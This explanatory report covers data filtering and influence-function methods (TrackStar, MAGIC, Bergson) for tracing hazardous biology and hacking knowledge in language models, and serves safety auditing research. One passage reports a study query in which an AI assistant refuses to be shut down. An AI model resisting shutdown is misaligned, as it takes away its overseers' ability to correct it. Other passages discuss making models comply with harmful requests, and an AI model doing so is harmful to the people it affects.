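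So a model with a near-chance score may still help someone who gives it the right papers or connects it to a search engine. It is unclear how much it would help, since the user could read the same papers without it. Casper and colleagues also know of no direct test of whether a large model ignorant of a field searches as effectively as one that knows it. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders, and the same may be true of models.

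### How far the test narrows down the source

Removing documents as a group avoids the problem of duplicates. In the influence formula, z is the whole set of removed documents and f is accuracy on the completion test. The influence of the set is 24.4 − 36.3, or about −12 points. Removing the set therefore eliminates the unfiltered model's entire lead over guessing on that test.

The set is very broad. In a labelled test, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were not hazard-related. The version that used the classifier still removed plenty of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of what that version removed from the midtraining data. The sample includes biomedical papers on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and lung transplants. It also includes a news report about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia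 article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

O'Brien and colleagues over-filtered on purpose to miss as little as possible. This suits a developer who wants a safe model, but it makes tracing harder. Perhaps a million of the 43 million documents supplied nearly all the knowledge, or perhaps the knowledge was spread thinly across most of the biomedical ones. The comparison can't distinguish these cases or rank the documents. O'Brien and colleagues also withheld the removed text as a precaution, so outsiders cannot examine it.

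Comparing the filters recovers some of the missing detail. In midtraining, the classifier kept about 3.9 million documents that the keyword list alone would have removed. Training data for the weak-filter model could include documents of this kind, while the strong filter excluded them. The weak-filter model scored 2.3 points higher than the strong-filter model on completion but 1.4 points lower on multiple choice. These documents therefore seem to have contributed little, and most of the midtraining effect, if there is one, to have come from documents that the classifier also rejected.

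Testing one of the published models could narrow the source much further. Its filter removes a document only if the classifier rates some part of it as more likely than not to be hazard-related, which took out 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the midtraining documents. The model is public, but Deep Ignorance reports no scores for it. If it also scores near chance on the completion test, the possible sources narrow from about 43 million documents to under 6 million. If it does about as well as the unfiltered model, then documents the classifier rated below that threshold must be enough to teach the same material. Anyone with the hardware to run a model of this size could run the test.

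The suite also includes models saved at the end of pretraining, which an auditor could test to see how much of the knowledge was there before midtraining began. (Researchers can also filter single tokens instead of whole documents, as a later section describes.)

The suite lacks a control that removes an equal amount of unrelated science, such as geology or astronomy. With one, researchers could tell how much of the drop came from losing hazard-related biology and how much from losing scientific writing in general. The weak filter partly addresses this gap. In midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents it removed with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, yet the completion score still fell by almost 10 points.

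It is also uncertain whether the same documents would account for a stronger model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with only slightly more parameters, scores 72.4%, and OLMo 2 7B scores 67.3%. A model that learns more from each document might pick up the same facts from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

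### Broad fields, narrow topics and harmful habits

Filtering has worked less well on other targets. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but not simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It has also failed for some narrower scientific topics. They don't explain why filtering works better on broad topics than narrow ones, but one plausible reason is that a narrow filter leaves related literature in the training data, and a model may be able to reconstruct the missing part from it.

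To study harmful tendencies, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make two 1.7-billion-parameter models comply with harmful requests. Both models came from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered one was only slightly harder to make comply through further training, and it was considerably easier to make comply with a prompt that contained examples of compliance.

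They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because only a small part of the corpus contains them. But complying with a request requires no particular fact. A model that follows instructions can already comply, and deleting examples of harmful compliance doesn't remove that ability. It may even remove examples that could teach the model what to refuse. This explanation fits the results, but two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the finding to large models.

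If they are right, an auditor can use topic-level retraining to trace what a model knows, but should not expect it to work as well for tracing how the model behaves. If a behaviour remained after retraining, it would also be hard to tell whether it came from text outside the removed category or the filter was poor. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers found one filter ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They add that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they filtered.

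### Hacking skill and hazards from harmless text

Even a filter that removed all dangerous text would fail if a model could learn a dangerous ability from harmless text. Casper and colleagues list whether this can happen as an open question, because language models can infer general facts from scattered details in their training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the model showed little sign of rebuilding the missing facts from the 91% of documents that remained, and its completion scores fell to about chance. But the model was small, and many facts about particular organisms are experimental results that nobody could deduce from other text. Hacking ability is more likely to emerge from harmless material. A model learns from ordinary coding data how programs work and how to test ideas patiently, and both help with finding weaknesses in programs.

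In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI published a comparison that speaks to this question. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot then tested the released model and a version trained without these cuts on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

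| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the hacking data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves about four in five tasks. The version without the cuts scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3 and the released model scored 47.7 points higher, so the released model kept about 83% of the improvement in hacking.

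Moonshot AI's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro was very different from the one in biology. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and made its cuts at those two stages. Kimi K3 had already gone through pretraining, so the cuts could not undo anything it had learned there.

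There are at least three explanations for the 47.7 points. Kimi K3 may have learned about security in pretraining and got better at using that knowledge as its general skills improved. The extra training in coding and long tasks may have produced hacking skill directly, which would be a clear case of harmless data producing a hazard. Or Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant material. The figures fit any mixture of the three.

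Maier takes the comparison as evidence that offensive ability emerges from general training data, because Moonshot had not set out to train the model to hack. Moonshot indeed had no such aim, but the mix included security tasks, and the 9.5-point drop shows that the security data as a whole mattered. Maier's view is better supported by how much ability remained after Moonshot removed that data.

Retraining could distinguish between the explanations. Moonshot would have to filter security text out of pretraining as well, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and then repeat the later stages with only general coding tasks. That would be enormously expensive for a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Outsiders lack the training data, so they could neither run this experiment nor check what the existing filter removed. An auditor could try a smaller version of the experiment on a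 fully open model, provided that the model was good enough at hacking.

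## TrackStar: scoring a whole corpus by its influence on the model

Researchers have to decide which documents to remove before they can retrain a model without them. O'Brien and colleagues chose theirs by topic. An auditor who doesn't know where a capability came from needs another method. Influence functions can rank the documents by estimating, from a single trained model, how its behaviour would change if a given document had been missing from the training data.

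*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a complete pretraining corpus of 365 million passages, or more than 160 billion tokens. Its method, TrackStar, searched the whole corpus for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to thousands of factual questions. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had searched only a small part of their pretraining corpora and covered fewer than 100 outputs.

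### Estimating a removal without retraining

Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss. The loss on a document measures how badly the model predicts its tokens, so a lower loss means that the model finds the text more probable. Let θ be the list of all the weights, L(z, θ) the loss on document z, and N the number of documents. Training then minimises

J(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)] / N

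Call the weights at the minimum θ\*. The query, q, is the output that the auditor wants to explain, such as a prompt together with the model's answer. The formula for the influence of z on q follows in four steps:

1. At θ\*, the gradient of J is zero. The documents' gradients cancel out, and no small change in the weights would lower the average loss.
2. Removing z takes its gradient, g(z), out of the sum. The remaining gradients no longer cancel at θ\*, and the imbalance is g(z)/N.
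3. The weights shift by some amount Δ until the gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on how quickly the gradient of J changes as the weights change. The Hessian, H, is a table of these rates, with a row and a column for every weight. Near θ\*, a shift of Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, so the new balance requires HΔ = g(z)/N. Solving for the shift gives Δ = H⁻¹g(z)/N, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
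4. The shift changes the loss on the query by g(q) · Δ, where g(q) is the query's gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Together, these steps give

change in the query's loss when z is removed ≈ g(q) · H⁻¹g(z) / N

This estimates the influence of z as defined earlier, with the loss on the query as f. A positive value means that the model would assign the answer a lower probability without z.

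Suppose a model has two weights and was trained on 100 documents. The Hessian of its average loss has 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1).

| | Document A | Document B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, g(z) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Product with the query's gradient, ignoring the Hessian | 6 | 3 |
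| After multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹g(z) | (0.5, 1) | (0.1, 2) |
| Product with the query's gradient | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Estimated rise in the query's loss | 0.015 | 0.021 |

B has more influence than A, although A looks twice as influential without the Hessian. A's gradient acts mainly on the first weight, and even a small change in that weight sharply raises the loss on the other documents, so removing A moves the weight very little.

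The estimate is nearly exact in this example. If every document's loss has the same curvature, removing A shifts the weights by (0.00505, 0.0101), and the formula gives (0.005, 0.01). The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop before that. Researchers typically add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it has an inverse. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would also have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store.

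In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic got around the size problem by approximating the Hessian with products of much smaller matrices. They applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. One of their queries was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene about a ship's computer that wants its crew to stay and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

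Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some passages with even more influence. They also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's.

### What TrackStar changes

TrackStar computes a short summary of each passage's gradient once and stores it for all later queries. The score of passage z for query q is the product of two such summaries:

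score(z, q) = Ḡ(z) · Ḡ(q)

where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [g(z) / √V] and Ḡ(z) is G(z) divided by its own length.

The innermost part is the gradient, g(z). For a passage, Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all its tokens. For a query, they use only the answer's tokens, so that the score concerns the answer and not the question.

Dividing by √V corrects for the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes during training. The optimizer keeps an estimate, V, of the average squared gradient for each weight, and takes smaller steps where gradients are usually large. Applying the same scaling to the scores prevents a few weights with huge gradients from dominating them.

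The random projection, P, compresses a gradient from billions of entries to 65,536. Each new entry is a random mixture of many old ones. The projection approximately preserves the angles between gradients, so TrackStar can compare the compressed versions.

R replaces the Hessian. It measures how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together across many passages, which approximates the curvature without computing second derivatives. Applying R^(−1/2) to both the passage and query gradients is equivalent to putting R⁻¹ between them, where the formula has H⁻¹.

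Chang and colleagues also adapt R to the task. Their queries all followed templates such as "… is located in the following country:", and passages that resembled the template kept ranking high whatever the fact was. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the queries:

R = λR(queries) + (1 − λ)R(passages)

Setting λ to 0.99 for the full corpus reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the queries have in common. This suits tracing separate facts, but an auditor tracing a whole field might lose the signal, because the biology is what questions about hazardous biology share. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to play down is somewhat subjective. They also report that an unmixed R does slightly worse.

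Finally, TrackStar divides each compressed gradient by its length, so scores lie between −1 and 1. Long passages tend to have large gradients whatever their topic. Without this step, a long page with the gradient (50, 2) in the two-weight example would score 7, more than three times as much as document B. After normalisation, the long page scores 0.42 and B scores 0.99.

But removing the long page would change the query's loss more than removing B. A normalised score measures how specifically a passage bears on the query and no longer estimates the size of the effect. An auditor can use it to rank documents, but can't add up the scores of a thousand documents to predict the effect of removing them.

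### The test against keyword search

Chang and colleagues trained their model on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text. They chose 5,415 facts and used several methods to retrieve ten passages for each. The methods that don't use the model included BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning.

The researchers measured whether the retrieved passages state the fact, as judged by a second language model, and how much the passages influence the model being studied. Retraining that 8-billion-parameter model for every fact was impractical, so they gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

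| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradients with optimizer correction only | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| The same, normalised | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised that probability less than TrackStar's selections did (0.52 points against 0.90).

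The influence test somewhat favours gradient methods. A training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient, so comparing gradients roughly predicts the step's effect. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage once more at the end of training, while an auditor wants to know what would have happened if the model had never been trained on it. Chang and colleagues did not retrain any model without the passages TrackStar found.

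The Wikipedia test also shows that a method that works on a small collection can fail on a larger one. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had done well at picking supporting sentences out from about 300 distractors per fact. Chang and colleagues reproduced that result, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.401 (a supporting sentence ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores ½, and so on). When TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

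### Why influential passages often don't state the fact

A model can get an answer right without having learned the fact. For example, it can guess from Lars Johansson's name that he speaks Swedish. TrackStar's top passage for that answer is a genealogical note about a different man, Lars Johan Larsson. Its top passage for the answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa is about an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. Of the passages TrackStar retrieved, 62% contain at least part of the answer's name, and many of them may simply make that name more probable in general.

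Other passages supply one step of an inference, or the form of the answer. A note that the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was born in Amsterdam supports the answer that his native language was Dutch. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

TrackStar has a different problem with very common facts. Among facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the retrieved passages state the fact, but the share drops for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. The model probably learns very common facts early, and once it predicts an answer confidently, further examples barely change its weights. TrackStar computes its gradients from the finished model, so the passages that originally taught a fact may no longer stand out.

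Some results are noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and video games. The score doesn't distinguish errors like this from real but indirect sources, so when an innocent-looking page ranks first for a dangerous answer, an auditor can't tell by reading the page whether it is an error or a real source.

TrackStar's retrieval scores were higher for larger models and for models trained for longer, so such models seem to rely more on passages that state the fact. TrackStar also helped to explain answers that were marked wrong, finding a supporting passage for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were in fact correct. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais is an actor, but the dataset expected "comedian".

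### An index for Dolma 3

TrackStar's index of C4 takes up 87 terabytes. Dolma 3 has 1.26 billion unique documents, about 3.5 times as many as C4 has passages. An index of Dolma 3 would need about 300 terabytes if it also stored 65,536 numbers per document, seven times the size of the exact-search index estimated earlier.

That figure is probably too low. Chang and colleagues' passages have at most 2,048 tokens, and many Dolma 3 documents are longer. Cutting the full mix of 5.9 trillion tokens into passages of that length would give about 2.9 billion passages and an index of nearly 700 terabytes. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536 numbers per passage, where Chang and colleagues stopped for lack of memory, so a 32-billion-parameter model might need more.

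Computing the gradients also takes the same calculations as training on the text once, so indexing all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take roughly as much compute as pretraining the model again. After that, each new query needs only one gradient and a pass through the index. An auditor could reduce the compute by indexing a sample, as researchers did when they applied TrackStar to Olmo 3 (a later section covers their results).

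### Comparing the estimates with retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence functions on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, removed them one at a time and continued training from the finished weights. In a network with 2,600 weights that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.87 for the test image with the highest loss. In ResNet-50, a far deeper network, it was 0.22. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

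The measurements were part of the problem. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change large enough to hide the effect of any single training image. They suggest measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the procedures behind the fragility finding, starting with models that meet the formula's assumptions.

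*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers the main defence, arguing that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the one researchers had been checking. The formula starts from the finished weights, and the constant added to the Hessian keeps the new weights close to them. The formula also ignores any progress the model would make by training for longer. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity with these features, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one adjusts the finished model to raise its loss on the removed example, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving far from its current weights.

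They then removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured effects.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
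| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are rough, with only 20 images per network, but they clearly show that the estimates match the PBRF fairly well and have almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues say that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. Whether it is good enough for an audit depends on what the auditor plans to do. The PBRF resembles unlearning, since both adjust a finished model. A developer deciding what to filter before the next training run needs to know the effect of retraining from scratch, and the results in the table give little reason to trust the estimates for that.

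Another difficulty is that the formula always estimates the effect of removing a group of documents as the sum of the estimates for its members, which is wrong for duplicates, for example. Bae and colleagues found that the error from such linear estimates rose sharply as they removed more examples.

Results on language models are mixed too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to the approximated Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

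### Errors that build up during training

Some newer methods follow the training run instead of assuming that the trained model is at a minimum of the loss. They estimate how leaving a document out of one step would have changed the weights, and carry that change through every later step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured where these methods go wrong by repeating training runs with one example left out of one step and comparing the real effect on the final model with the estimate.

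A large part of the error came from a mismatch with the optimizer. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also rescales each step using past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, and its estimates agreed better with the measured effects in every setting they tried:

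| Model and training | Learning rate | Rank correlation, plain gradient descent | Rank correlation, AdamW version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A higher learning rate makes the estimates worse because it makes each training step larger. The estimates also get worse the more steps the model takes after reading a document, because each step adds some error. This makes pretraining a hard case. Chang and colleagues' model took 187,000 steps, and nobody has checked these estimates over a run that long.

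TrackStar partially corrects for the optimizer and uses only the final checkpoint, so it doesn't accumulate errors across training steps. But it ignores when a document appeared in training and what the model had already learned by then.

Deng and colleagues think researchers can diagnose and reduce these errors. They derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable estimates. In small image classifiers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. An auditor could use a similar formula to set aside documents whose scores are too unreliable to use. MAGIC, which a later section describes, aims to match retraining much more closely but needs more computation per query.

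### Can the scores find the data that mattered?

An auditor may not need to know the exact effect of each document, as long as the documents behind an ability rank highest. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested such rankings, using retraining to establish where an ability came from. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or mention a particular fact. They kept only the test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item belonged to the removed set.

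They compared three gradient methods implemented in the open-source Bergson library: TrackStar, K-FAC (a close relative of the method Grosse and colleagues used) and a plain comparison of gradients with no curvature correction. All three usually gave the removed sentences higher average scores than the rest, but the top-ten results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The share was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other, with TrackStar the best of the three. These shares are far above chance in a search through 5 million sentences. Still, someone who deleted the top ten sentences for a fact would mostly delete sentences that don't mention both of the things the fact connects.

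BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best gradient method on one other pattern, but it did worse on the remaining two and on facts. The comparison on facts is a little unfair to BM25 because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct and an incorrect answer. With a keyword method, the scores for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only because of the country name. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

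Many of the apparent misses were relevant. In the grammar tests, most of the high-scoring sentences outside the removed set were partial evidence, as "The boy hurt his knee" is for "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, since models do learn from single mentions. But 22% of the top ten were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these to normalisation. Dividing by length keeps long pages from dominating, but it gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

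The retraining results also show that facts are hard to remove. The reported percentages imply that the model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts its corpus supports. The filtered model lost only 261 of them, even though the filter removed every sentence it could find that mentions both names. The filter probably missed some sentences that were worded differently, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts. If this also holds for hazardous facts, even a perfect list of the passages that state them would omit much of the text the model learned from.

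Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their models were far smaller than the one Chang and colleagues used. Influential passages seem to become more relevant as models grow, so larger models might give better results.

### Simpler tools for the same job

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares gradient methods with alternatives that need less compute on practical tasks. It includes LESS, which resembles TrackStar without the curvature correction, but not TrackStar itself.

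The task closest to a safety audit is to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless set also contains examples in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request. The table shows how well each method ranks the unsafe conversations above the harmless ones, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Ordinary harmless conversations | With refusals added |
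| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of internal activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The classifiers, which use only the text of the conversations, lost almost no accuracy when Jiao and colleagues added the refusals. But the gradient methods mistook many refusals for unsafe conversations because the two look alike. This is a serious weakness for cleaning post-training data, since deleting the refusals could make a model more dangerous.

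Gradient methods were also not worth the extra computation for choosing pretraining data. In one test, the average score across seven general benchmarks was 49.8% with randomly chosen text, 50.3% with text chosen by comparing gradients and 50.6% with text chosen by a classifier for educational value. The gradient comparison multiplied total computation by 11, while the classifier increased it by 7%.

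Gradient methods did better at tracing facts once Jiao and colleagues made keyword matching harder. The researchers replaced names in the training examples with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a false fact. With Pythia 1B, LESS placed 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, against 31% for BM25 and 38% for activation similarity. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the best gradient method and activation similarity tied at 63%.

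The safety task favours classifiers over gradient methods. It scores methods on finding conversations that people have labelled unsafe, whether or not those conversations changed the model, and a classifier can be trained on such labels. Jiao and colleagues did test the effect on models by removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retraining, and the models became safer. Classifiers are also no help when the source of a harmful behaviour looks harmless, so auditors have more reason to spend compute on gradients in those cases.

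## Searching for the hazardous tokens in biology text

Deep Ignorance traced a model's WMDP-Bio score to about 43 million documents but did not show which documents, or which parts of them, mattered. In 2026, researchers at EleutherAI trained one of the filtered Deep Ignorance models on a smaller body of text, made up of hazard-related biology papers. They scored every token in it by its effect on WMDP-Bio, then retrained the model to check the scores.

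*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents the experiment as a case study for an open-source library of the same name. The library implements TrackStar and several other attribution methods for models with billions of parameters. The case study uses MAGIC, the most accurate of these methods.

### Differentiating through a training run

Influence functions start from the finished model and assume that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced, drops that assumption and works through the training run itself. It gives each training example a multiplier, normally 1, and setting the multiplier to 0 removes the example. Since every training step is a calculation, the whole run amounts to one very long formula that turns the multipliers into a finished model. MAGIC computes how the query's loss responds to each multiplier:

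1. Train the model with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. On the finished model, compute how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each weight.
3. Go back one training step. Compute how each example in that step affected the loss, and how the loss depends on the state of the model just before the step.
4. Repeat this back to the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

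Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the example's target. Example A comes first and has a target of 4, so the weight moves to 2. Example B has a target of 10, so the weight then moves to 6. Working backwards, B contributed 4. A contributed 2, but the step on B halved that to 1.

| Removed | MAGIC's prediction for the final weight | Final weight after retraining |
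| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |

With a squared-error loss, the influence-function formula predicts that removing A would change the weight to 7, which is a change in the wrong direction. The formula assumes that the weight has settled where A and B balance, but two steps are too few to reach that point. MAGIC predicts each single removal correctly but not the joint removal, because A's effect is no longer halved once B is removed.

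Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that one query with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, two standard approximations took 20 to 100 times as long as training. A query can be the average loss over a whole benchmark, so one backward pass can score all the training data against WMDP-Bio. But MAGIC needs another pass for each additional query, so tracing the 868 harder WMDP-Bio questions separately would take as much compute as 2,600 to 4,300 training runs.

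*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces this computation by running the backward pass on a few well-chosen combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. The largest language model it tests has 92 million parameters.

### Where the predictions are accurate

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model and compared the measured losses with MAGIC's predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a small Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. Older methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC became less accurate as they increased the share of data removed, up to 20%, because it assumes that the effects of removing individual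 examples add up.

These results depend on two conditions. First, the training run must be repeatable, with the same starting weights and data order each time. MAGIC therefore predicts what one particular run would have produced, whereas the definition of influence used so far averages over many runs. An auditor who wants the average has to repeat the analysis with different random seeds.

The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's multiplier changes the slopes only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't score the data from those steps.

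Quirke and colleagues repeated the test on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. In the first version of their paper, from June 2026, they removed either random subsets of the data or subsets of documents with similar scores, where one subset held the highest-scoring documents, the next held those just below, and so on. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

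| Method | Random subsets | Subsets grouped by score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Random subsets all contain a similar mix of helpful and unhelpful documents, so their true effects differ little and small errors in the scores can change their ranking. The effects of grouped subsets differ much more. Someone who filters a corpus removes the highest-ranked documents, so the right-hand column is closer to an auditor's task. The methods that need less compute do fairly well there.

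The GPT-2 run lasted only 36 training steps. With smaller batches and 73 steps, MAGIC's correlation on random subsets fell to 0.85, and Quirke and colleagues note that training was less smooth. In their September 2026 revision, they got 0.983 with even smaller batches after adjusting a sensitive optimizer setting. High accuracy therefore seems to take some tuning, and a pretraining run is far longer than these runs, with hundreds of thousands of steps.

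### Scoring tokens against WMDP-Bio

For the biosecurity experiment, Quirke and colleagues started from the strongly filtered 7-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance model, which scores not far above chance on WMDP-Bio. In the revised version, they fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, about 85% from the hazard-related papers that accompany the benchmark and 15% from the Deep Ignorance midtraining data. They trained only a small set of added weights. The query was the average loss on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, in multiple-choice form.

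MAGIC scored each token by how much training on it helped the model answer those questions. Some tokens had negative scores, meaning that training on them made the answers worse. Quirke and colleagues tested the scores differently in each version of the paper.

In June they retrained the model with extra weight on the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised accuracy on 868 questions by 3.11 percentage points (27 more correct answers). Retraining with the extra weight raised it by 4.61 points (40 more), and giving the same extra weight to the highest-scoring 10% of whole passages instead raised it by 3.81 points (33 more).

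A difference of 13 questions between two single runs is weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't control for the extra training on biology papers, which might have raised the score whichever tenth of the tokens Quirke and colleagues had given more weight.

The September test has that control. Quirke and colleagues retrained the model once without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and once without a random 10%. The loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062 without the highest-scoring tokens and by 0.003 without the random ones, a 21-fold difference. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, removing the highest-scoring tokens lowered the typical probability of a correct answer by about 6% (from 30% to 28.2%, for example), and removing the random ones lowered it by 0.3%.

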